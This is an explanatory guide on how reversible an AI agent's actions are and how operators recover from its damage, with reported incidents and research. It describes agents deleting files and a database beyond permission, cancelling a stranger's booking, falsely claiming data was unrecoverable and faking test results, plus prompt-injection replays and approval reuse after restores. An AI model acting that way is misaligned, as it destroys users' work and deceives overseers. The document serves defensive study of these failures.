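### The Antigravity drive deletion

In November 2025, a photographer and graphic designer from Greece, identified as Tassos M, was using Google's Antigravity agent to build a program to sort photographs by rating. To clear the project's cache, the agent ran the command `rmdir /s /q d:\`, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* (2026). On Windows, this deletes everything on drive D without asking for confirmation. The command would have been routine if it had ended with the cache folder's name.

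The command bypassed the Recycle Bin, so the computer had kept no copy to restore. But The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) reports that Tassos had backed up most of the files on another drive. He had been running the agent in "Turbo" mode, which lets it execute commands without user input, and he accepted part of the responsibility for that.

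### The Claude Cowork photographs

In February 2026, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork to organize his wife's desktop. The agent asked permission to delete temporary Microsoft Office files, and he agreed, according to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*. It then deleted 15 years of family photographs, which he had not approved. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes the agent's explanation that its script had run a delete command on a folder it took to be empty.

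The photographs were not in the Trash, and Apple's backup program, Time Machine, didn't help. Davidov, quoted in NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, said he called Apple, whose staff pointed him to an iCloud feature that keeps files for 30 days after they disappear from iCloud Drive. He said he then watched tens of thousands of files load.

Apple had saved the earlier state and Davidov was entitled to restore it, but he didn't know the copy existed. If he had called five weeks later, the copy would probably have been gone. Waghmare and Sufi write that claiming an action is restorable also requires a verified recovery path, which Davidov lacked. An operator can verify one by deleting an unimportant file the way the agent would and then restoring it.

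### The lost waitlist place

Andrew Bird had an agent built on OpenClaw that booked popular gym classes for him. In *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, he writes that the agent found it could book classes months early and cancel other members' reservations. Bird was fourth on a waitlist and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent tested the flaw by removing the person in first place, which moved Bird up to third. His post doesn't mention the removal, but an August 2026 ABC News report quoted in *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) does.

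When Bird asked the agent to undo this, it replied "I can't add them back," according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. The booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, but apparently checked who was adding one. The person was known to have been first in line, but neither Bird nor his agent had the authority to restore that place. The gym's staff presumably could have, though by then the person might have made other plans.

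The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) recommends having a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly those that may affect other companies' services or other users. An operator can also look for one-way permissions in advance by checking, for each action the agent's account can perform, whether the firm can perform the opposite action.

### Four kinds of action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, divide an agent's actions into four classes:

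- *Idempotent* actions leave the outside world unchanged, such as reading a file.
- *Reversible* actions have an exact inverse, such as creating a file, which the agent can delete again.
- *Compensable* actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee.
- *Irreversible* actions have no compensation, or only one that costs too much, such as deleting the only copy of a document.

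Programmers use "idempotent" more broadly, for any action that has the same effect whether it is done once or twice. Deleting record 4471 is idempotent in that sense because a second attempt changes nothing. A supplier that describes a delete tool as idempotent is promising only that a retry is harmless.

Zhai and colleagues argue that how hard a mistaken action is to correct depends on its class, not on how capable the agent is. A mistaken read needs no correction, and a reversible action needs only its inverse. A compensable action always leaves some loss, and nothing can fully correct an irreversible one. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it limits how much a better model can help. A better model may make fewer mistakes, but it can't unsend an email. To make the remaining mistakes easier to correct, someone has to change the tools or postpone the irreversible steps.

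They also propose a "reversibility ratio", the share of a task's tools that are idempotent or reversible. If six of the wholesaler agent's eight tools qualify, the ratio is 0.75, and by their formula at least 25 of every 100 actions can be expected to cause unavoidable harm if they are wrong. That is true only if the agent uses its tools about equally. An agent that runs 95 searches and deletes five customer records takes far fewer such actions, so an operator learns more by counting actions than by counting tools.

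### The classes R0 to R4

In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi published a scheme that sorts actions into five classes, with a suggested level of freedom for the agent in each. The examples here are from the wholesaler.

| Class | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Searching for duplicate customers | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Correcting a phone number after saving the old one | Act, then notify |
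| R2, compensable | Ordering catalogs that the printer will cancel for a fixed fee | Ask, or act within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Removing an employee's access to the database | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Emailing the customer list to another company | Never act alone |

An action's worst effect determines its class, and any action the software doesn't recognize counts as R4. Saving a copy can lower an action to R1 only if the software confirms the copy before the action runs. A copy of a file can't lower the class of a payment or a disclosure.

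The two schemes disagree about email. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, because nobody can make the recipient forget it. An apology is probably good enough for a farewell note sent to an active customer, but it isn't for a message that discloses other customers' prices. An operator could reasonably treat emails that use fixed templates as compensable and anything the agent itself writes or attaches as irreversible.

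A tool's name often isn't enough to tell whether its actions can be undone. The Antigravity command was harmless or disastrous depending on the folder. A database command that begins with "SELECT" normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes something. In the researchers' tests, even closing a browser tab destroyed a draft in some editors but not others.

### Tool labels and the registry

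Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol. They labeled 333 of the tools R0, meaning that they change nothing. They labeled 115 of the other 203, or 57%, irreversible.

The protocol already lets a tool's maker attach hints, such as whether the tool is read-only or destructive, though it warns users not to trust hints from an untrusted source. The researchers converted these hints into their own classes and could compare them with the registry's labels for 481 tools. The two differed for 118 tools, or about a quarter. The hints were stricter for 85 and more lenient for 33. Ten tools that the registry labels irreversible had a read-only hint. Some of the differences were unavoidable because no combination of hints translates into "compensable".

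If an operator required approval for tools at R2 or above and relied on the hints, it would skip approval for 20 tools that need it according to the registry and require approval for 41 that don't.

The registry's labels are drafts that the researchers wrote with AI assistance, so these figures don't show that the hints are wrong. Sufi later reviewed 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed, and gave a rating to 148. Of those ratings, 75 (51%) matched the registry's, 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. The sample was spread about evenly across the classes, so 51% is not an accuracy rate for the whole registry.

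R1 is the least certain label, and it matters most because it lets an agent change things without asking. The review rated only two tools in its sample R1, although the sample included all 31 tools that the registry labels R1. An operator can use the registry as a first guess, but should treat "restorable" as unproven until someone has carried out a restore.

### A replay of recorded attacks

The researchers also checked which actions their software would have held for approval in 2,158 recorded runs of an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In 949 of the runs, someone had planted instructions in the data to hijack the agent. The attack succeeded in 47 of these runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of the 47. The other 1,209 runs were ordinary tasks.

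| Rule for asking | Attack actions held, of 29 | Requests per ordinary run |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about the most severe actions | 9 | 0.90 |
| Ask before anything that writes | 18 | 1.57 |
| Reversibility classes, with a check on data leaving | 29 | 1.57 |
| The same, but treating web visits as ordinary reading | 18 | 1.56 |

All 11 additional attack actions involved visits to web pages. A visit looks like reading, but the address an agent requests can contain data, which whoever runs the site then receives. Once an agent has read any data, the software treats a web request as a possible leak unless the operator has approved the destination. Without that check, the classes caught no more than the simple rule. An operator could get much of the benefit by blocking unapproved websites and requiring confirmation before any action that writes.

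The replay shows only that the software would have asked a person for approval. That person would still have had to refuse, and the result leaves out the 18 successful attacks that the researchers couldn't trace to an action.

### Searching for an inverse action

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, test a stricter approach, in which software looks for a way to undo each action before allowing it. Someone first writes a list of which tools can reverse which others. When the agent proposes a change, POLAR uses the list and the current data to assemble a sequence of steps that would undo it. Each step gets a score from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores close to 1, a compensation loses points for whatever it can't restore, and an irreversible effect scores 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

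score of the sequence = lowest score of any step

If the score is below 0.80, or if no sequence exists, POLAR refuses the action. It doesn't test whether the undo would actually work.

Kang and colleagues ran six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecommunications company. The table compares task scores, which run from 0 to 1, with and without POLAR.

| Setting | Models that improved | Largest gain | Largest loss |
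|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 | +0.18 | −0.12 |
| Shop | 1 of 6 | +0.03 | −0.24 |
| Telecommunications | 3 of 6 | +0.05 | −0.06 |

In the shop, POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges. These are hard to reverse, but customers may legitimately want them, and blocking them stops the agent from doing its job. At the airline, the weaker models did better and the two strongest did worse.

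Even the airline gains may not come from the search. In a separate test with one model, the researchers removed every kind of undo except exact inverses. The airline list contained none of those, so POLAR refused almost every change, yet the task score still rose by 0.09, about as much as with the full system. The task scores also measure completed tasks, not prevented harm. For an operator, the main lesson is that how hard an action is to undo doesn't settle whether it is right, so a low reversibility score is a good reason to ask someone but a poor reason to refuse automatically.

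### Five responses for an operator

An operator can give each of an agent's actions one of five responses. For the wholesaler, the result might be:

| Response | When it fits | Examples | What must be in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | The action changes nothing and sends nothing out | Searching; listing duplicates | A read-only account and a list of approved websites |
| Save a copy first | The change stays in the firm's own data | Editing an address; merging two records | A confirmed copy that the agent can't delete |
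| Delay | Someone can cancel the action before it becomes final | Deleting customers; sending farewell notes | A waiting period, and a person who checks the queue |
| Ask a person | The action is hard to undo but sometimes right | Refunds; freight bookings; changes to staff access | A request that shows exactly what will happen |
| Forbid | The task never requires it, and a mistake would be severe | Deleting backups; exporting the customer list; changing strangers' bookings | Credentials that don't permit it |

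Delay is the most useful response for messages. An operator can't recall an email once the agent has sent it, but can easily cancel one that is held until the next morning. Delay works poorly for urgent messages, such as a delivery confirmation that a customer needs today.

The table should account for how many records an action affects. Merging two records and merging 5,000 use the same tool, but staff could check only the smaller merge by eye. The wholesaler might have the agent save a copy before merging up to ten records and ask a person before merging more. An unlisted action should go to a person until someone has classified it.

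The operator should enforce the last column through account permissions or a gateway, not through instructions to the agent. Some hosted products offer only "allow" and "ask" settings. In those products, the operator can forbid an action only by leaving it out of the account's permissions, and may have to rely on the database for copies and delays.

### Keeping approvals from becoming a habit

Frequent approval requests wear people down. The ordinary runs in Waghmare and Sufi's replay averaged about seven actions, and their software would have requested approval for more than one in five. Of the 770 ordinary runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. If the wholesaler's agent did 50 such tasks a day, the office manager would get about 79 requests. Reading each for 30 seconds would take 39 minutes. After a month without problems, most people would probably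 click "approve" after three seconds instead, which would take four minutes in total.

Wang and colleagues point out that an approval step can also be missing for the one operation that matters. Approvals didn't protect the user in the Antigravity case, where Tassos had turned them off, or in the Cowork case, where Davidov approved a description that didn't match what the agent then did.

In the replay, saving copies removed only one of 1,904 requests, because very few of the ordinary tasks consisted of changing private files. An agent that mostly edits a firm's own records should benefit much more.

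Grouping requests also helps. If the wholesaler's agent wants to delete 600 customers, approving each deletion separately would take five hours at 30 seconds each. A single request could instead show the rule used to select them, the total, and the ten who spent the most last year. A salesperson would quickly notice a seasonal buyer among those ten. But one careless click could then approve all 600 deletions, so there should still be a delay before the records are permanently deleted.

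The request should describe the action using data from the system that will carry it out, not the agent's summary. Davidov would probably have stopped at "Delete the folder 'photos', containing 15,000 files", but did not stop at "delete temporary Office files". The harness must then run exactly the command it displayed. If nobody answers, the action should not go ahead.

The firm can check whether people are approving requests out of habit by recording how long each decision takes and how often they refuse. If the office manager has approved 300 requests in a row at two seconds each, either the requests are too trivial to need a person or the manager isn't reading them. The firm should review a sample to find out, and move the harmless kinds to "allow" or "save a copy first" so that people pay attention to the rest.

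## Reversing what an agent has already done

An operator can start repairs once the agent has stopped. The order matters because a hasty restore can destroy evidence and erase work staff have done since.

### The order of work

1. Confirm that the agent has halted and that nothing it started is still making changes.
2. Preserve the records, including a copy of the damaged data.
3. List the side effects, using the logs of the services the agent changed.
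4. Restore everything that has a usable earlier copy.
5. Compensate for the rest.
6. Check the result in every affected service.

A running agent can redo changes that someone has reversed, as the wholesaler's agent did when the IT contractor restored 300 customer records while it was still running. The contractor should also pause any scheduled job that reads the damaged data, such as a nightly export to the accounts, because it would copy the errors elsewhere.

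Copying the damaged data before restoring a backup is easy to skip, but the data is hard to recover afterward because a restore usually overwrites it. The copy shows what the agent did and may be the only record of the orders staff have entered since the last backup.

To list the side effects, staff can search each service's log for the agent's account during the hours it ran. They can then give each change a row with the time, the record, the values before and after, and whether anyone has changed the record since. The agent's own summary is a poor substitute for the logs because it can omit effects that no tool reported to the model, such as a standing order that the database cancelled automatically, and can describe other effects incorrectly.

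*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that run continuously, recommends linking every effect an agent has on the outside world to the record that justified it. Someone who later finds a bad record could then trace what followed from it. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered any way to roll back.

Some repairs can't wait for a complete list. If a held email will go out at five o'clock, or a trash folder will empty tonight, staff should deal with that first.

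### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, an online platform for creating software. After nine days, the app's database held details of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" and told the agent to change nothing without permission.

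The agent deleted the data anyway. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* quotes the agent's explanation that the database had appeared empty and that it "panicked" and ran `npm run db:push`. Programmers typically use this command to make a database's structure match their code, and doing so can discard data. The word "panicked" explains little, because a language model can produce it whatever the cause.

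The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't roll back. Slashdot's *Replit Wiped Production Database, Faked Data to Cover Bugs, SaaStr Founder Says* quotes its claim that it had "destroyed all database versions." The claim was false, and the engineer Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried the rollback against the agent's advice and got his data back. Fortune writes that Lemkin recovered the data manually, but a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery.

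Replit's quick-start guide, as quoted by The Stack, already described a rollback feature that also reverts database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the company had backups and a "one-click restore." Lemkin later told Fortune that if he had known then what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent's claim and found out that it was wrong.

A false claim that data is gone can do more harm than the deletion itself. Operators who believe the claim may stop trying to recover the data, overwrite it, or let the backup expire. AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* describes an agent that also produced fake data and fabricated test results. Some restored records could therefore be fake, so staff should not just count them but also compare a sample with a source outside the app, such as old emails or invoices.

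According to the quick-start guide, a rollback discarded everything after the checkpoint, including the user's own edits and the conversation with the AI. The records therefore need saving first, because an operator who rolled back before exporting that conversation would have lost much of the evidence.

SFist (2025) reports that Masad called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. Replit began separating development databases from production ones automatically, improved its rollback system, and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, users can now return a development database to a checkpoint and a production database to a chosen moment in the past 7 or 28 days, depending on their plan.

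Two effects of restoring data on Replit could still surprise someone in a hurry. Replit warns that restoring a scheduled backup replaces the current data, which customers can then recover only with help from its support staff. Replit also explains that returning the production database to an earlier moment doesn't change the app, so the user has to roll back and republish the app separately. Otherwise newer code may run on older data, and a similar mismatch made Knight Capital's losses worse.

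### Why restoring an agent does not restore the world

Many agent products save checkpoints of the agent's own state, such as its conversation and its place in the task. Restoring a checkpoint returns the agent to that point but does not undo its effects on other systems, such as payments it made or emails it sent. The restored agent has no record of what it did after the checkpoint, so it may repeat those actions.

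*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) describes how restoring an agent from a checkpoint can lead to a double payment. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes the transfer, then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls. The service returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The software automatically restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent sends the money again, so Bob receives $1,000 in total.

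Banks and payment services guard against repeated requests by having the sender attach an idempotency key, a unique reference for the action. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the first result and doesn't move the money again. This works for ordinary programs, which send the same request when they retry. But a language model writes a new request after a restore. In the example, it makes up a new key, so the bank treats the repeated transfer as a new one.

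The researchers tested this with Anthropic's Claude Code software, running on the model Qwen3-32B and connected to a simulated bank. The agent repeated the payment in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. Because the test used only one model and one simulated bank, it can't establish how often this happens in practice. But the researchers also found reports of related faults in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, including resent emails in CrewAI and repeated charges in n8n.

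Restoring an agent from a checkpoint can also make a used approval usable again. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent saves a checkpoint before carrying it out. Anyone who later restores that checkpoint gets an agent whose approval looks unused, and could use that approval to delete a different customer's data. This worked in both attempts against a service that checked only whether the approval was genuine. A service that kept a list of used approvals refused every attempt.

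Even if the agent repeats no actions, a restore may not fix the problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again. The wholesaler's twelve-month rule is a fault of this kind. An AI model judged the runs, and most of the tasks involved answering questions, so the proportions may differ for office work.

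### Keys and records of released effects

To prevent repeated payments, the harness or gateway should create the idempotency key from the business event instead of the model's wording. For a refund on order 1027, the key could be "refund-1027." The key then stays the same however the restored agent phrases its request, so the payment service recognizes the repeat.

The key has to distinguish intended second payments from accidental ones. If a customer returns two items from order 1027 a week apart, "refund-1027" would block the second refund, so the key should include the return number. Services may also delete keys after a time, so before restoring an agent from an old checkpoint, an operator should ask how long the keys last.

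ACRFence instead uses a gateway that logs each irreversible tool call and its result. After a restore, a second language model compares every new request with the log by amount and recipient, ignoring details such as reference numbers. If the new request matches an old one, the gateway returns the recorded result without repeating the action. If it differs, the gateway blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. The gateway also warns the agent if it is about to reuse an approval that has already been used.

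Zheng and colleagues have not yet built ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could misjudge a request or be deceived. Two genuine $500 payments to the same supplier would be an obvious difficulty.

A small firm can do the comparison by hand. Before resuming an agent from a checkpoint, the office manager can get a list of everything the bank and mail server have handled since that checkpoint and remove those items from the agent's task. This is more reliable than telling the agent not to repeat them.

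### Steps that each have a compensating step

Databases can group several changes into a transaction, so that either all take effect or none do. A job that involves a bank, a mail server and a freight company can't work this way, because no single system controls all three. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed sagas for long jobs. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a saga as a job divided into small transactions, each with a compensating operation that can undo its effects.

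Suppose an agent books a flight (T1) and a hotel (T2), but the car rental (T3) fails. The compensating steps C2 and C1 cancel the hotel and the flight:

T1 → T2 → T3 fails → C2 → C1

The compensations run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If the wholesaler's agent creates a customer account and then places an order on it, staff need to cancel the order before deleting the account.

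A compensating step can also fail. When an agent tries to cancel a flight, the airline's system may be down or the free cancellation period may have ended. A retry could issue a second refund, so compensating steps need idempotency keys just as the original actions do. If retries don't help, a person has to take over.

### Three systems that undo agents' actions

RAC applies sagas to agents whose steps nobody knows in advance. It logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary, then prompts a language model for an alternative. If neither works, it uses the log to compensate each completed action in reverse order.

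Perera and colleagues first tested RAC on simulated customer service, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. A task counted as successful if the agent completed it, or handed it to a person without leaving side effects. With RAC, the success rate rose from 82% to 97% for an airline, from 90% to 100% for a shop, and from 45% to 99% for a telecommunications company. SagaLLM, an earlier system that plans the whole job in advance, did about as well.

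The researchers then added three tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention, and ran each three times.

| Task | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Machines break down permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

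The flight task is the closest to a real reversal, because the agent has to cancel two successful bookings. When the researchers repeated it with a stronger model, GPT-5.4, all four methods failed in all three runs. The comparison with SagaLLM is also uncertain, because its published code didn't work and the researchers had to modify it. In an extra test without limits, the modified version got stuck replanning and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations, which suggests that automatic repairs need rate limits too.

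Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a set of agents that repair faults in cloud computing systems. Before each attempted repair, STRATUS records the state of the system and calculates a severity score:

severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service commitments + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights *w* reflect how much each problem matters. If the score is higher after the attempt, STRATUS undoes its actions, starting with the latest, and can then try something else. In tests with GPT-4o on 13 simulated faults, it fixed nine. It fixed three when it could retry but not undo, and two when it had only a single attempt. Failed repairs apparently left the systems harder to fix. This supports undoing a bad fix before trying another, which people repairing an agent's damage could also do.

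*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines snapshots with compensation. The agent works in a sandbox whose files and running programs Planarian can save and restore. For each change to an outside database, a proxy between the agent and the service saves the old rows, makes the change, and records which rows are new. These three operations succeed or fail together. To roll back, Planarian reverses the database changes from last to first, then restores the sandbox. It also notifies the agent of the rollback, so the agent doesn't continue as if its earlier work still existed.

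In 50 database tasks, Planarian added 3% to the total time, including a rollback. In nine system administration tasks, it added 1%. The tests did not measure how often a rollback left something behind.

Each system depends on work that an operator usually can't do for a hosted product.

| System | What a developer must supply | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| RAC | A compensating tool for each tool, and a way to find its inputs, such as a booking number | A language model guesses; if it finds nothing, RAC assumes the tool has no side effects |
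| STRATUS | An undo operation for every action, and a measure of the system's health | STRATUS refuses the action |
| Planarian | A sandbox, and a proxy written for each outside service; the prototype covers SQL databases | Planarian refuses the request |

RAC's assumption is dangerous for operators. Email has no compensating tool, so RAC could treat 40 mistaken messages as harmless. The published procedure also stops at the first compensation that fails, which would leave the earlier actions in place. Someone choosing a product should ask which of its tools have a tested undo and how the product handles actions taken with the others.

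RAC and STRATUS also need a signal that something has gone wrong, but an agent can cancel the wrong orders without any command failing. RAC can check for such mistakes if the developer writes a prompt describing them. Otherwise, a person has to notice them. Planarian lets a user start the rollback, which suits this case better.

### When staff have changed the same data

STRATUS and Planarian both assume that nobody else is changing the data, but in an office somebody usually is. Waghmare and Sufi, who proposed the R0 to R4 classes, tested what happens when a colleague edits a file after an agent has changed it. They compared three ways of undoing the agent's edit and got the same results on each of four test files.

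| After the agent's edit | Restore the saved file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Works | Works | Works |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person | Leaves the file for a person |

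A three-way merge compares the backup, the agent's version and the current version to work out who changed what. The simple restore brought back the file's earlier contents exactly in every case, so a check against the backup would have passed even though a colleague's paragraph was missing. Staff therefore need to check both that the agent's changes are gone and that everyone else's remain.

The researchers found the same problem in Git, which stores file history as a series of saved changes called commits. A common undo command steps back by one commit, which worked only when the agent's commit was the latest. If a colleague had committed something afterwards, the command removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's. The colleague's file was still on disk, but someone looking at the history might not have realized it.

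In SQLite, a small database program, the agent's updates took effect immediately, so a later rollback command had nothing to undo. In another test, the agent created a table and someone then added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look as it had before the agent acted, but it also erased the new row.

A conditional reverse update avoided these losses because it restores an old value only if the current value is still the one the agent wrote. It worked when nobody had touched the record or when someone had changed a different record. When someone had changed the same record, it left the newer value in place.

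These tests were small, used invented data, and made edits one at a time. In a busy database, a record could change between the check and the restore, so staff should stop editing the affected records during the repair.

### Forty wrongly cancelled orders

Suppose the wholesaler has a second agent that cancels unpaid orders. One morning it misreads a payment field and cancels 40 orders that customers have paid for. Each order is for one product and costs $150. For each order, the agent also refunds the money, returns the goods to available stock and emails the customer. By the time the office manager stops the agent at eleven, staff have changed six of the 40 stock records the agent had updated.

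Restoring last night's database would make things worse, although it would be the quickest repair. The firm would lose the morning's new orders and the six stock changes. The restored database would also list the 40 refunded orders as paid, so the warehouse would ship $6,000 of goods without payment.

The IT contractor checks that the agent has made no further changes, copies the current database and exports the logs. The order system shows 40 cancellations, the payment service 40 refunds, the stock system 40 edits and the mail server 40 messages. If one count were 41, staff would have to find the extra item before going on.

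The operator restores the stock reservations first, because other customers can now buy the released goods. A conditional reverse update restores the 34 records that have not changed since the release, which reserves those goods for their original customers again.

Someone has to review the other six by hand. In one record, 12 units were available before the agent acted. The agent released the eight units of the cancelled order, making 20, and a salesperson then sold five, leaving 15. Restoring the old figure of 12 would ignore that sale, so the right figure is 15 − 8, or seven. But the same subtraction would be wrong for a second record, where an employee has already changed the number back. In a third, only three units remain and the order needs eight, so the firm can't fill it until the next delivery.

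The contractor then reopens the orders as "awaiting payment." The office manager asks the payment service whether it can still cancel any of the refunds. For orders whose refunds can't be cancelled, the firm needs new payments. It shouldn't charge customers' saved cards without asking, because the customers were told their orders were cancelled and may have bought the goods elsewhere. A single-use payment link for each order prevents a customer from paying twice.

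Nobody can recall the 40 emails, so the firm sends corrections. Staff repair the stock records first, because until then they don't know what they can promise. A strict saga would start with the corrections, since the agent sent its emails last. The corrections should still go out the same day. Each one explains that the cancellation was a mistake, confirms the refund, and offers to hold the goods until Friday if the customer wants to pay again. The customer whose goods have run out gets a phone call. The office manager checks the text and takes the recipients from the mail server's log, so that the correction goes only to customers the agent emailed.

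If 32 customers agree, the firm recovers $4,800 of the $6,000. It cancels the other eight orders properly and releases any goods it was holding for them. Staff then check that each of the 32 orders has exactly one new payment, that the other eight customers still have their refunds, and that the six hand-corrected stock figures match the shelves. The list of side effects has 160 rows, four for each order. The repair is complete when every row has an outcome, even if the outcome is that the customer said no.

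## Training people, testing the stop and restarting the agent

An operator can have a working stop button, a restore procedure and a named person in charge of both, and still fail to stop an agent in time. Accident records for aircraft and escalators, which have had stop controls for decades, show how a control can work as designed without helping the people who need it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX airliner has an automatic system called MCAS, which pushes the nose down when a sensor indicates that it is too high. At first, MCAS relied on a single sensor. On October 29, 2018, that sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The Phnom Penh Post's *Damning report issued Lion Air crash* quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that neither the flight manual nor the crew's training had covered MCAS. Associated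 Press' *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019) adds that the investigators also blamed the aircraft's design and its maintenance.

The same aircraft had the same fault a day earlier, with a crew who knew no more about MCAS. But a third pilot was riding in the cockpit's spare seat, and that pilot's help seems to have been crucial, according to the Anchorage Daily News article *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design certification* (2019).

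According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, regulators ordered airlines after the crash to give pilots Boeing's written instructions for this fault, but did not require formal training. Pilots could flip either of two cutout switches to disconnect the motor that moves the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail that MCAS uses to lower the nose. Ethiopian Airlines added the instructions to its manuals.

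Four months later, on March 10, 2019, a sensor failed just after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019), from Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, gives the times from the flight recorders.

| Time after the first automatic command | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The system moves the stabilizer nose-down for nine seconds |
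| 12 seconds | The pilots partly correct this with electric switches on their controls |
| 20 seconds | The system moves the stabilizer nose-down again |
| 28 seconds | The pilots partly correct it again |
| 35 seconds | The first officer calls for the cutout switches, and the captain agrees |
| 41 seconds | The system sends a third command, and the stabilizer doesn't move |
| 1 minute 54 seconds | The first officer reports that moving the stabilizer by hand isn't working |
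| 3 minutes 11 seconds | The pilots' electric switches move the stabilizer slightly nose-up |
| 3 minutes 20 seconds | The system moves it nose-down again, and the aircraft dives |

The crash killed all 157 people on board, although the cutout worked and the crew used it within about 40 seconds. The cutout also disconnected the pilots' electric switches. As Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* notes, this left them only a hand-operated wheel for moving the stabilizer, which was still well below its original position. The aircraft was flying very fast, and at high speed the force of the air can make that wheel extremely hard to turn. The electric switches worked at 3 minutes 11 seconds, so someone must have reconnected the motor, presumably to raise the nose. This also reconnected MCAS while the sensor was still faulty.

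Investigators disagree about whether the crew could have recovered. Ethiopia's final report called the dive "unrecoverable" and blamed only Boeing, while American and French investigators criticized the report, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). The Americans believed that a crew following the existing procedures could have recovered. Even if they are right, a written page was not enough preparation for two pilots dealing with several alarms at once.

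An operator can create the same problem in an office system. Suppose the wholesaler's IT contractor restores customer records through the same database account as the agent. Disabling that account stops the agent but also blocks the repair, and re-enabling it lets the agent back in. The contractor needs a separate account for repairs and should practice restoring records while the agent's account is disabled.

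### The Davis station escalator

Stopping the escalator at Davis station, where a man died after a fall in February 2026, required no skill beyond pressing a red button. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about 12 people walked past him before someone called the emergency number, roughly 18 minutes after he fell. Perez adds that two riders pulled at him briefly and moved on. They evidently noticed he was in trouble but didn't connect this with the button.

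The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. On July 31, the same escalator caught a woman's clothing. According to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026), the person ahead of her pressed the stop, and the woman escaped with a hand injury. The campaign may have helped, but so may the rider's position right in front of her.

The manager of a Washington station shut down the escalators about 57 seconds after a fall, according to the safety commission's report *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (WMSC, 2026). One case proves little, but the manager was on duty and responsible for the station, whereas each rider in Boston could assume that somebody else would act. Perez writes that Washington's transit authority once avoided publicizing its stop buttons for fear of pranks, and put up prominent signs only after an escalator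 strangled a rider.

### Why pilots rarely abandon a bad landing

Even pilots, who train for years, rarely use a stop that the rules require. If an aircraft is too fast, too high or wrongly configured near the runway, airline policies require the crew to go around, which means abandoning the landing, climbing and trying again. About 4% of approaches are unstable in this way, and crews go around in only about 3% of those, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017). At those rates, about 400 of every 10,000 approaches are unstable, and crews go around in about 12 of them.

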